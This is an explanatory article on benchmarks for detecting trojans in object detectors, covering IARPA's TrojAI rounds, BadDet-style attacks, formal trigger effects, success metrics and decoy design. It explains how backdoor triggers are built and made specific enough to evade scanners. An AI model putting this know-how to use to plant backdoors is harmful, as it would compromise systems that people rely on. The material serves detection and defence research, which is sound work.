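# Benchmarks for Detecting Trojans in Object-Detection Models

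## Object detectors, trojans and the question a benchmark asks

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a set of rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "bear" or "stop sign" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers use detectors in areas such as driver assistance, surveillance and medical imaging. A trojan (or backdoor) is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A trojaned detector works normally on ordinary images, but when the trigger is present it may miss or mislabel an object, detect one that is not there or put a box in the wrong place.

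A benchmark for trojan detection is a collection of object detectors, some labeled clean and others labeled trojaned. It tests model scanners, which take one detector at a time and return the probability that it contains a trojan. TrojAI, a program of the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), produced two such benchmarks, in 2022 and 2023, and researchers have tested scanners on them since.

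### From an image to a handful of boxes

A detector scores many candidate boxes across an image and then discards nearly all of them. *ODSCAN*, the paper in which Cheng, Shen and colleagues introduced a scanner of the same name, describes the steps for SSD, a common type of detector. For an image of 300 by 300 pixels, SSD always produces 8,732 candidates, each with a position, a class and a confidence. A filter then removes every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, usually 0.05. Several of the remaining candidates tend to fit the same object, so a last step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, about eight boxes per image remain on average.

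NMS identifies duplicates by how much boxes overlap, usually measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical ones. NMS drops a box if another box of the same class overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and has at least as high a confidence.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a bear and four candidates. The coordinates below give each box's top-left corner (x1, y1) and bottom-right corner (x2, y2). The original column headings list both x values first, but in that order the third box would run from 0.30 back to 0.05, so the headings must be a mistake.

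| Class | x1 | y1 | x2 | y2 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kite | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.01 | Below the filter |
| Bear | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Below the filter |
| Bear | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | Duplicate |
| Bear | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Final output |

The kite and the first bear fall to the 0.05 filter. The other two boxes are each 0.50 wide and 0.80 high, so each has an area of 0.40. They share the strip from x = 0.30 to x = 0.75 and from y = 0.10 to y = 0.85, which gives

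intersection = 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.3375

union = 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.3375 = 0.4625

IoU = 0.3375 / 0.4625 ≈ 0.73

The overlap of 0.73 is above the NMS threshold of 0.5 and both boxes have the label "bear", so NMS removes the less confident one and the detector reports a single bear at 0.92. (The overlap equals the confidence of one of the boxes by coincidence.) With a threshold of 0.75, the detector would have reported two bears. It would also have reported two objects if the less confident box had the label "kite", because NMS only compares boxes of the same class.

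Types of detector differ in where the candidates come from. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes one-stage models such as YOLO, which predict boxes and classes directly across the whole image, from two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each one. Both kinds produce a large pool of candidates before NMS. A third design, DETR, outputs a small set of boxes directly and doesn't use NMS. The pool matters for trojans because a trigger can change what is detected by changing the scores of existing candidates. To make a bear vanish, it only has to lower the scores of the boxes on the bear, and to make a false kite appear, it can raise the score of a candidate that would otherwise be discarded.

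The standard measure of a detector's accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough; many evaluations, including Zeng, Duan and colleagues' *ODPure* (2026), require an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per class. Suppose the test images contain two bears and the detector reports three bear boxes, of which the most confident and the least confident are correct. Precision is 1 when the first bear is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so the average precision is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of these numbers over all classes and, in some versions, over several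 IoU thresholds.

A good mAP on clean images is no evidence against a trojan. Wang and colleagues trained trojaned detectors for their own tests, using attacks that disrupt every object in the scene, and kept only those with an mAP above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 under attack. But a trojan that affects only one box in a crowded image may barely change the mAP even when the trigger is present. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test cases in which the intended effect occurs.

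### Trojans, errors and adversarial patches

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the program's call for proposals, explains trojans with an example about traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but the attacker can later make a self-driving car run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on it. *Spotlight* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which led the program's testing, illustrates a trojan in an object detector with a picture of an airfield, where a plane parked next to a red X disappears from the detector's output.

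The trigger has to be rare, because routine testing would expose the trojan if yellow squares turned up on stop signs every day. NIST's glossary entry *trojan* includes rarity in the definition for this reason. The attacker also needs some control over when the trigger appears, although it can be a natural object. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but has a trojan that makes it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. This precision separates trojans from data poisoning in general, which may only make a model perform poorly.

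Unlike a trojan, an ordinary error, such as confusing two traffic signs in fog, is not planted by anyone and has no built-in trigger. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, points out that a network that consistently mislabels one category might be trojaned or just badly trained. False positives were a major problem throughout the program, and many came from plain misclassification.

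Adversarial patches are even harder to distinguish from trojans. To make one, the attacker starts with a finished model that nobody has tampered with and searches for a pattern that makes it fail. The result can be a large, visible sticker that works from many angles, much like a trigger. The difference is that someone who plants a trojan chooses the pattern and builds the response into the model, while an adversarial patch exploits a weakness that training left by accident. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the two behave very similarly, and researchers have even used adversarial perturbations as triggers.

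TrojAI's evaluators tried to make trojans easier to distinguish from accidental weaknesses. They trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, and required high accuracy so that fewer ordinary errors would look like trojans. The 2019 call also promised triggers that would meet a minimum size and work under varied lighting and viewing angles, because fewer accidental weaknesses meet that standard. Adversarial examples still showed up as false positives, as the call had predicted.

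A benchmark's answer key records what its makers did to each model during training, but a scanner can examine only the finished model. If a clean detector has a glaring weakness to some patch, a scanner that flags it loses points, even though a buyer might want the warning. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and acknowledge that they blur the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one.

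### What the buyer has to work with

TrojAI assumes that someone else trained the model. The user has bought it, commissioned it or downloaded it from a public repository, and wants to know whether it is safe to deploy. IARPA considers the more obvious defence, securing the training data, impractical when data sets are vast and crowdsourced. Many developers also adapt models they found online, and a trojan can survive the adaptation.

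Under the 2019 call, a scanner gets what a paying customer might have: the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training sets) and possibly a few valid inputs. It does not get the training data, a known clean copy to compare against, or any input that contains the trigger, and no human may help it. Cheng and colleagues assume the same for object detectors, usually with about 20 clean images per class, and assume the attacker controls the whole training process. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the documentation for the second of the two collections, likewise describes a folder of clean example images for each model.

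Work from 2026 keeps the same basic situation but varies what the defender has and knows. Wang and colleagues don't need the weights, but they do need the candidate boxes before NMS and class counts from the training data. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about repairing detectors, assumes the defender has a compromised model and a small clean data set but does not know the attacker's goal.

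A buyer who had a triggered image, such as the picture of the plane beside its red X, could cover the X, run the detector again and compare the boxes. Without one, the scanner has to find signs of a trojan in the weights or work out what the trigger might be. It can't try every possible trigger, because the 2019 call ruled out brute-force search and the planned space of triggers was large enough to defeat it.

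Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Model repositories have hosted files that run malicious code, but that is a more conventional kind of attack. Researchers therefore planted the trojans in these benchmarks themselves, and nobody can yet check how closely they resemble what a real attacker would plant.

Detecting a trojaned model is also different from detecting a trigger in an image. A scanner checks the model before deployment, and the user can reject the model if the scanner flags it. Trigger detection runs while the detector is in use and examines each incoming image or the resulting boxes, so the trigger may be present in the data it examines. Neither result determines the other, because a trojaned detector gives correct boxes on almost every image, and a picture with a red X in it is harmless to a clean detector.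 Zeng and colleagues object that both approaches discard either the model or the image, and propose cleaning the image instead so that the detector can keep working. The model can also be repaired, but Reese and colleagues warn that this always reduces accuracy on clean inputs, with no benefit if there was no trojan. TrojAI's object-detection rounds cover only the detection of trojaned models.

### How TrojAI came to object detection

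IARPA presented the planned two-year program to potential participants in February 2019, and the Army Research Office published the call that May. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added a second phase to cover more kinds of AI and the repair of trojaned models. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the main research teams came from Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International. NIST shared the testing with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute.

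In each round of the program, the evaluators trained a new set of models, published some with the answers and kept the rest hidden. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how teams submitted their scanners as software packages, NIST ran them on the hidden models, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard. Outside researchers could also enter.

The first rounds were about image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture. According to Reese and colleagues, this was partly because researchers on adversarial examples already usually tested on image classifiers. The other reason was that in an image model one can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the output, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct a trigger. This is less direct with text, which comes in discrete units. The 2019 call covered only classifiers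 at first, with audio and text as likely extensions and question answering or game playing as a more distant prospect, and it did not list object detection.

The object-detection round came after four rounds of image classification and five on text. Majurski (2022) announced its opening on 27 July 2022 in *Round10 is Live on the Leaderboard*. The move was partly practical, because the evaluators already had software that could compose artificial scenes from backgrounds, foreground objects and triggers. Reese and colleagues call extending it to detection "a natural next step". Detection also let the evaluators study pictures with several objects and triggers that could do more than change a label.

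Round 13, the second on object detection, opened on 10 March 2023 despite the "feb2023" in its official name. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, said it was meant to study detectors with more spare capacity than those trained on COCO, meaning models that are large for their task. The two object-detection rounds contain 918 of the 19,264 models in the program's final tally, or just under 5%.

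## What a trigger makes the detector do: suppressing, relabelling, adding and moving boxes

The triggers in TrojAI's object detectors have four effects, which NIST calls evasion (a missed object), misclassification (a wrong class), injection (a false object) and localization (a misplaced box). Round 10 used only evasion and misclassification, while Round 13 used all four. Cheng and colleagues defined these effects as formal conditions on the detector's output, which can be used to check whether a trigger has worked.

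### Four effects on one bear

The conditions need a few symbols, slightly simplified here:

- x is a clean image, and x ⊕ t is the same image with the trigger t pasted in.
- M(x) is the full pool of candidate boxes for the image, and P(M(x)) is the short list that remains after the confidence filter and NMS.
- bₛ and yₛ are the true box and true class of the source object, which is the object the trigger acts on.
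- yₜ is the target class, the class that the attacker wants the detector to report.
- r is the box that the trigger itself occupies.
- ∈ means "is in the list" and ∉ means "is not in the list".

Without the trigger, P(M(x)) must contain exactly the true boxes with their true classes. (This is an idealization, since no detector is perfect.) With the trigger, the conditions are:

relabelling: (bₛ, yₜ) ∈ P(M(x ⊕ t))

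suppression: (bₛ, yₛ) ∉ P(M(x ⊕ t))

injection: (F(bₛ, r), yₜ) ∈ P(M(x ⊕ t))

In relabelling, the detector outputs a box with the target class at the object's true position. In suppression, it outputs no box with the true class at that position. In injection, it outputs a box with the target class at a place given by F, a rule that the attacker chooses. F can depend on the position of the source object or the trigger, or it can always give the same place.

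Moving a box takes two conditions at once:

absence: (bₛ, yₛ) ∉ P(M(x ⊕ t))

presence: (F(bₛ, r), yₜ) ∈ P(M(x ⊕ t))

Here the class stays the same, so yₜ = yₛ, and the box moves by a fixed shift c, so F(bₛ, r) = bₛ + c. Cheng and colleagues define a trojan in an object detector generally by this pair of conditions, and treat the other effects as special cases. They say this definition summarizes known attacks and may not cover future ones.

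In the earlier example, the detector correctly reported one bear, in a box from (0.25, 0.10) to (0.75, 0.90). Suppose the target class is "kite". For injection, suppose the trigger also covers the region of the weak kite candidate, which the filter normally discards.

| Effect | Rule for the new box | Output with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | F = bₛ | Kite from (0.25, 0.10) to (0.75, 0.90) |
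| Suppression | No new box | Nothing |
| Injection | F = r | The bear as before, and a kite from (0.05, 0.50) to (0.22, 0.80) |
| Moving | F = bₛ + c | Bear from (0.50, 0.10) to (1.00, 0.90) |

In the last row, the box has moved right by half its width, which leaves an IoU of 0.33 with the true box. The localization triggers in Round 13 move a box by its full size up, down, left or right, so the old and new boxes touch but don't overlap. This bear is too big for a full shift, because half of its box would end up outside the picture.

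### One zebra or the whole herd

Many images contain several objects of the same class, so TrojAI distinguishes local triggers, which affect only the object they sit on, from global triggers, which affect every object of the source class. Reese and colleagues illustrate a local trigger with a COCO photograph of a group of zebras. The detector misses the one zebra with the trigger patch on it but finds all the others. A global trigger would have made the detector miss every zebra in the group.

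Formally, a local suppressing trigger makes the suppression condition hold for one object, and every other true box has to stay in the output. A global trigger makes the condition hold for every object of class yₛ, and only the true boxes of other classes have to stay. A global trigger can be anywhere in the scene, including the background, whereas a local one usually has to be on the object.

How close a trigger must be to an object is separate from how many objects it affects. Cheng and colleagues give an example from Round 13 in which a trigger changes the class of an object next to it but has no effect from farther away. They found this in many TrojAI models. In models where a distant trigger did work, a close one worked too.

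Even TrojAI's global triggers affect only objects of the source class. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests six attack goals, three of which are "untargeted", meaning that they don't single out one class. Untargeted suppression removes every box in the image, and untargeted relabelling changes each class to a different one in a cycle. The scene-wide attacks that Wang and colleagues studied also have no fixed pair of source and target class. Cheng and colleagues' definition fits these attacks poorly, because it is based on one source object and one target class.

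### A mislabelled bear and a missing one

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+*, a study of how well attacks on detectors work, that relabelling and suppression both have to remove every confident box that gives the object its true class. Relabelling must also replace that class with the target class.

To make an object disappear, a trigger has to suppress every candidate box for it, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards a duplicate only when it overlaps a higher-scoring box. Suppose a trigger lowers the bear's best candidate from 0.92 to 0.01 but leaves the duplicate at 0.73. The duplicate is now the highest-scoring box for the bear, so NMS keeps it and the detector still reports a bear.

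A relabelling trigger must also raise the "kite" score of at least one candidate. If it turns the first candidate into a kite but leaves the second as a bear, NMS keeps both because their classes differ.

A relabelled bear still has a box around it, marked "kite", so anyone who compares the output with the picture can see the mistake. If the trigger suppresses the bear instead, there is no box, class or confidence to check, and someone has to look at the original picture and notice that the bear wasn't detected.

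Even then, a single missed zebra in a group looks like an ordinary error, because all detectors overlook some objects, particularly small ones. The sign of a trojan is that the detector repeatedly misses the zebra with the patch but not zebras without it.

The patch could also cause a miss by covering part of the object. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced trojans for object detectors, tested this by running clean detectors on images with its triggers placed on objects. Detections disappeared for fewer than 5% of the objects, compared with 55% to 80% for the trojaned detectors, so the patch alone explains little of the effect. The user of a model scanner can't run this test, because they have neither the trigger nor a clean detector for comparison.

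### Background as a class

Relabelling turns one class into another, and the other three effects turn out to do the same if "background" counts as a class. Every candidate that the detector doesn't report is, in effect, a background box. Some detectors give each candidate an explicit background score, and others treat a candidate as background when all its class scores are low. The four effects are then:

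| Effect | Change of class |
|---|---|
| Relabelling | Bear to kite |
| Suppression | Bear to background |
| Injection | Background to kite |
| Moving | Bear to background in the old place, and background to bear in the new place |

On this account, a box appears to move when one candidate box drops out of the detector's output and another, which was already among the candidates, enters it.

This only works if there is a suitable candidate in the new place. A 300 by 300 pixel image has room for about two billion boxes, far more than SSD's 8,732 candidates. To test whether the candidates are enough, Cheng and colleagues ran a clean SSD model from Round 13 on an image, drew 100 random boxes and found the candidate that best fitted each one. For most boxes, the best IoU was above 0.5, which is close enough to count as the same place. This was a small test of one model, but the result is unsurprising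 because SSD spreads its candidates across the whole image.

They also examined the candidates inside a Round 13 model with an injection trojan. On a clean image, the background candidates they plotted all had low confidence for the target class. When they added the real trigger, confidence stayed low for most candidates and rose sharply for a few, so the false object did come from existing candidates that changed class.

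The general definition needs a small change to fit this scheme. For suppression, the target class is "background", so the presence condition requires a background box in the final output, which never contains one. The condition makes sense only when applied to the candidate boxes before filtering, which is also where Cheng and colleagues' scanner searches for triggers.

The reduction is also approximate. A detector calculates the coordinates of its candidate boxes from the image, so a small change to the image can shift a box slightly without changing any class.

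### Three borderline outcomes

The formal conditions classify each outcome as a success or a failure, but real detectors also produce results in between. Suppose a trigger lowers the confidence score of a bear's box from 0.92 to 0.06. The score is above the 0.05 filter, so the box stays in the output and the suppression condition fails. But an application that displays only boxes above 0.5 no longer shows the bear, so in practice the attack has worked.

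Chan and colleagues take the user's viewpoint and count an object as vanished when its confidence falls from above 0.5 to below it. In their tests, the vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger, and over 80% of them were below 0.15. Some may therefore have passed a 0.05 confidence filter.

Average precision can stay the same despite the change, because it depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values. If the test images contain one bear and the detector reports no false bears, a correct box gives an average precision of 1 whether its confidence is 0.06 or 0.92.

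In another case, the detector reports both a kite and a bear around the same animal. This satisfies the relabelling condition, which requires only that the kite is present, but violates the general definition, whose absence condition also requires the bear to be gone. The general definition is better for supporting a claim that the trigger changes an object's class. The relabelling condition may be enough for an attacker who only needs the target class to appear, for example to make a car brake for a person who isn't there.

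A box can also drift. If it slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is 1 − s of its area and the union is 1 + s, so

IoU = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

The IoU falls to 0.45 when s is about 0.38, which for the bear means a slide of 0.19 of the image width. At the usual threshold of 0.5, this counts as both a missed bear and a false detection. Someone counting suppressed objects would record a success, even though the user still sees a box marked "bear" over most of the animal. If the box had slid by 0.16, the IoU would have been 0.51 and the box would have counted as correct.

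Repeating the count with a lower IoU threshold helps to distinguish drifted boxes from suppressed ones, because only the drifted boxes reappear. For relabelling, Dunnett and colleagues raised the threshold instead. Their results hardly changed until it passed 0.8, so the relabelled boxes had evidently stayed in place.

### BadDet's four attacks

Many papers on trojaned detectors use attack names from Chan and colleagues instead of TrojAI's. Chan's group tested four attacks on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with images from COCO and the older PASCAL VOC collection. The last column gives the range of attack success rates they reported.

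| Name in BadDet | Effect | What it acts on | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation attack (OGA) | Injection | The place where the trigger is | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification attack (RMA) | Relabelling | The object next to the trigger | 59–88% |
| Global misclassification attack (GMA) | Relabelling | Every object in the image | 47–76% |
| Object disappearance attack (ODA) | Suppression | The object next to the trigger | 55–80% |

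Adding an object was the easiest effect to produce. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like, whereas a trigger that makes a person disappear has to cancel out the person's features. Global relabelling was harder than regional relabelling because one trigger in the corner of the image had to affect objects elsewhere.

BadDet uses two terms differently from TrojAI. Its global attack changes every object in the image, whatever its class, whereas a global trigger in TrojAI affects only objects of the source class. In BadDet's disappearance attack, the "target class" is the class that vanishes, which TrojAI would call the source class. BadDet has no attack that moves a box. Its categories are still used in 2026, although Zeng and colleagues reduce them to three (misclassification, disappearance and generation) and drop the distinction between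 regional and global.

### What to count as a success

The attack success rate sounds like a single measure, but each effect needs its own version. These follow from the general definition, with the addition that the trigger must have made the difference:

| Effect | A success is | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | No box of the true class on the object | Triggered objects that the detector finds without the trigger |
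| Relabelling | A box of the target class on the object, and none of the true class | Triggered objects |
| Injection | A new box of the target class in the intended place | Triggers |
| Moving | A box of the true class in the new place, and none in the old place | Triggered objects that the detector finds without the trigger |

For injection, the intended position of the false box can differ from the trigger's own box. Chan and colleagues trained the detector to report a person in a 30 by 60 pixel box centred on a 9 by 9 pixel trigger. The IoU of trigger and box is 81 / 1,800, or 0.045, so anyone who compared the false box with the trigger would record every successful injection as a failure.

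Suppression is the easiest to miscount, because of ordinary misses. Suppose that someone puts triggers on 100 bears. The detector finds 80 of them without the trigger, and only 8 of those 80 with it. There are at least three ways to calculate the success rate:

| Method | Trojaned detector | Clean detector that finds 80 either way |
|---|---|---|
| Bears missed, out of all bears | 92% | 20% |
| Bears lost because of the trigger, out of all bears | 72% | 0% |
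| Bears lost because of the trigger, out of those found before | 90% | 0% |

With the first method, even a detector without a trojan appears to have a 20% success rate. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) reports an extreme case of this problem in detectors that take class names as text. One of the simpler attacks included for comparison had a suppression rate of 100% on a set of vehicle images, yet the average precision for the attacked class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. On mushroom images the rate was also 100%, although the average precision rose from 61.73 to 78.93 with the trigger.

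Raj and Arora conclude that a model can get a perfect success rate by suppressing the class whether or not there is a trigger. This can't fully explain the result for vehicles, because a model that had stopped finding them wouldn't have an average precision of 78.57, about the same as before the attack. The model probably still produced the correct boxes but with confidences below 0.5, so they counted as vanished in the success rate but still counted towards average precision. Raj and Arora's remedy, which works in either case, is to call a suppression attack successful only if the trigger at least halves the average precision for the class and the model does better on clean images than it did before they adapted it.

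The success rate also depends on the unit counted. Chan and colleagues count objects, Cheng and colleagues define the rate as a share of images, and *CIS-BA* (2025), which tests attacks on video, counts frames. Suppose each image contains four triggered bears, and each bear has an independent 50% chance of being labelled a kite. The success rate per object is 50%. At least one bear changes in 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of images, and all four change in 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A rate per image is hard to interpret unless the paper says which of these it reports.

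None of these rates shows whether a trigger affected more objects than it should. If a local trigger removed the whole group of zebras, the triggered zebra would still count as a success. Detecting this requires a separate count for the zebras without the trigger. *CIS-BA* has a related check, the "false trigger rate", which is the share of frames without a valid trigger in which the attack still happens.

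### How BadDet+ changed the measurements

Dunnett and colleagues re-examined earlier attacks with stricter measures and built a stronger attack, BadDet+, which interferes with the training process as well as the data. They make a separate test image for each object, with a trigger on that object only. For relabelling, the ASR is the share of triggered objects for which the detector reports the target class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They add a true detection rate (TDR), the share for which it still reports the true class. A successful relabelling attack should have a high ASR and a low TDR.

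The table gives their results on COCO for Faster R-CNN, FCOS (a one-stage detector) and DINO (a successor to DETR). The last column, the share of objects with only the target class, isn't in the paper but follows from the ASR and TDR. This share must be between the ASR minus the TDR and 100% minus the TDR, and these limits are close together.

| Detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | Only the target class |
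|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 99.5% | 75.9% | About 24% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 99.3% | 2.8% | About 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 99.5% | 44.7% | About 55% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 99.5% | 3.2% | 96–97% |
| DINO | BadDet | 99.3% | 58.3% | 41–42% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 97.3% | 1.5% | 96–97% |

The two attacks have almost the same ASR, but on FCOS the original BadDet attack replaced the true class on only about a quarter of the objects. On most of the rest, the detector reported both classes. Chan and colleagues had considered this possibility and also compared the output on triggered images with the true labels. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the mAP fell from 67.2 to 29.1. A score of 29.1 suggests that many true labels survived, but it is an average over the whole data set and can't be used to count the objects that kept them.

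BadDet+ wasn't always better than the original attack. On YOLOv5, with traffic-sign images and triggers in fixed positions, the original attack had a higher ASR (97% against 92%) and a lower TDR (3% against 8%). Dunnett and colleagues attribute such differences to training. YOLO and DINO learn to match one prediction to each object, while Faster R-CNN and FCOS can match several, which leaves more boxes that may keep the true class. This explanation fits the traffic-sign results, where the original attack had a TDR of 6% on DINO and 86% on Faster R-CNN, better than it fits the COCO results, where the TDR was higher on DINO than on Faster R-CNN.

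The choice of test objects can also change the ASR. For regional relabelling with Faster R-CNN on COCO, Chan and colleagues reported 63%, while Dunnett and colleagues reported 99% for nominally the same attack. Dunnett and colleagues made the trigger a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and left out triggers under 4 pixels, which excluded any object whose shorter side was under 40 pixels. Chan and colleagues attributed their lower rate to COCO's many small objects, so this exclusion probably explains part of the gap, although the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

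For suppression, Dunnett and colleagues define the ASR as the share of triggered objects on which the detector doesn't report the true class. This is the first method in the bear example, so it includes ordinary misses. They mainly criticize the use of mAP as evidence that objects have disappeared. UBA, an earlier suppression attack, reduced the mAP of FCOS to 4.89 on images with a trigger on every object, but only 29% of the triggered objects disappeared. Much of the drop in mAP came from duplicate boxes and from phantom boxes near the objects, which lower precision. On DINO, the same attack reduced mAP to 0.19 and removed 98% of the objects.

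Some earlier tests also kept the trigger at one fixed size. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the object, the attack success rate of another suppression attack on Faster R-CNN fell from 62% to 38%.

The problem with mAP also affects newer collections of test models. Wang and colleagues required a very low mAP under attack. Such a score shows that the detector fails when the trigger is present, but not whether the objects vanished, changed class or got lost among false boxes.

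## What counts as a trigger: shape, colour, texture, place and decoys

As far as the published descriptions show, the triggers in TrojAI's object-detection rounds are small polygon patches that the evaluators placed either on an object or in the background. The patches came from the program's image-classification rounds. NIST's *image classification aug2020*, the documentation for one of those rounds, describes polygons with 3 to 12 sides.

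The evaluators later added textures to make the patches harder to find and reconstruct. In one example from Round 13, a striped square makes the detector label a roundabout in an aerial photograph as an "airport". Reese and colleagues show another trigger placed inside a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art.

### Patches or colour filters

The classification rounds also had what TrojAI calls "Instagram triggers", which changed the colour of the whole image, for example by giving it a sepia tone. They are a problem for scanners that search for a compact patch, because there is no patch to find.

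NIST's documentation for Round 13 mentions Instagram triggers once, but the sentence is probably left over from an earlier round. Other parts of the page are clearly out of date. It describes the object detectors as question-answering models, and it gives the number of trigger conditions as three but lists four.

Several details suggest that Round 13 used only patches. The files for each model include a picture of "just the trigger", which would make little sense for a filter. The effects of injection and local triggers depend on the trigger's position, which a filter doesn't have. Reese and colleagues discuss filters only for classification. Cheng and colleagues also assume a patch. Their scanner, which searches for polygons, flagged 95% of the trojaned models they tested from the two rounds.

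There is less information about Round 10. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022), the record for its training data, mentions only "an embedded trigger". Round 13 has a metadata file that lists every model's settings, so anyone who downloads the collection can check for filters.

### Four conditions and their near-misses

TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, announced that triggers could now have conditions attached. A condition is a property that the pattern must have in order to work. If a pattern lacks the property but is otherwise the same, the model must ignore it. Round 13 has four such conditions:

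| Condition | Pattern that works | Near-miss that must do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A red square on the bottom left of the object | The same square on the top right |
| Spectral (colour) | A red square | A blue square |
| Texture | A striped grey square | A plain grey square |
| Shape | A red square | A red triangle |

The shape example comes from NIST. NIST defines the first three conditions only for triggers that change an object's class, but they can also apply to triggers with other effects. For example, if a red square makes the detector miss a bear, the detector must still report a bear that has a blue square on it.

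The spatial condition restricts where on the object the patch works. Round 13 found that many triggers stop working when they are far from the object, but with a spatial condition, even a patch directly on the object can fail. If a trigger works only in one quarter of the object's area, a scanner that has reconstructed the pattern perfectly but tries it at random places on the object will succeed only about 25% of the time, and may discard the correct pattern.

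Conditions also allow one class to have several triggers. Reese and colleagues give an example in which a red polygon changes class 2 to class 3 and a blue one changes it to class 4, so the blue polygon is a second trigger rather than a near-miss. With a spatial condition, the two patches can be identical, and position alone determines the new class. TrojAI put up to four triggers in one model.

### Decoys in trojaned and clean models

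A spurious trigger is a pattern that appears in the images but must have no effect. NIST lists two cases for Round 13: a trigger in an invalid configuration, such as the wrong colour, and a trigger in a clean model.

Decoys prevent the model from learning a simpler rule than the evaluators intended. Suppose red squares appear in a detector's training images only on bears, and those bears are always labelled "kite". The detector may learn that a red square means "kite", whatever is underneath. It would then label a zebra with a red square "kite" too, although the trojan was supposed to affect only bears.

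The evaluators therefore also put the patch on objects of other classes and left their labels unchanged, so the detector had to learn the combination of patch and class. AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, quotes an explanation that uses the sticky note from the traffic-sign example. The note causes an error on a stop sign but probably not on a yield sign, so the real trigger is "the stop sign plus the sticky note".

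Injection triggers are an exception. In Round 13, they make the detector report the patch itself as an object, so the model should learn to recognize the patch. There is no source class to combine it with, but near-misses in shape, colour or texture still make sense as decoys.

Clean models also have spurious triggers. NIST doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is to keep the comparison fair. If only trojaned models were trained on images containing polygons, a scanner could score well by detecting the effects of that training, without detecting any harmful behaviour.

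### A red square on a bear

Suppose the evaluators want a local trigger that changes a bear to a kite if the bear has a red square on it, but not if it has a red triangle or a blue square. The training images need to include at least the following:

| Training image | Label | Wrong rule that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Bears, kites and zebras without patches | Their true classes | "Bears are kites" |
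| A bear with a red square | Kite | "Patches never matter" |
| A bear with a red triangle | Bear | "Any red patch works" |
| A bear with a blue square | Bear | "Any square works" |
| A zebra with a red square | Zebra | "A red square turns anything into a kite" |
| Two bears, one with a red square | One kite and one bear | "A red square changes every bear in the picture" |

Without decoys, a detector can learn to respond to only part of the trigger. Suppose a simple detector gives points for three features (the patch is red, the patch is square, the object is a bear) and reports a kite if the total is at least 1. If it is trained only on bears without patches and bears with red squares, it can give 1 point for red and none for the other features. This fits all the examples, but the detector would also report a kite when it sees a red triangle.

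The red triangle and the blue square rule this out, but the detector could still give 0.6 points each for red and square and none for the bear. A red square would then score 1.2 on any object, including a zebra. Once the examples include the zebra, any two features must total less than 1, and all three must total at least 1. Giving each feature 0.4 points works, since two features score 0.8 and all three score 1.2.

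Even then, the trigger isn't limited to one exact pattern. If orange counts as 70% red, an orange square on a bear scores 0.28 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.08 and still works as a trigger. Excluding it would take another decoy. A real detector doesn't add up three numbers, but it can also respond to patterns that its training examples didn't rule out.

### Trigger specificity

Specificity is the degree to which a trojan responds only to its exact trigger. Training the model not to respond to near-misses increases specificity, which makes the trojan harder to find.

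A trojan with low specificity can be easy to detect. *Tracks*, the task description for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition on image classifiers, describes a scanner that simply tries random patterns. It averages the network's class probabilities over many images with such patterns and calculates the entropy of the average:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

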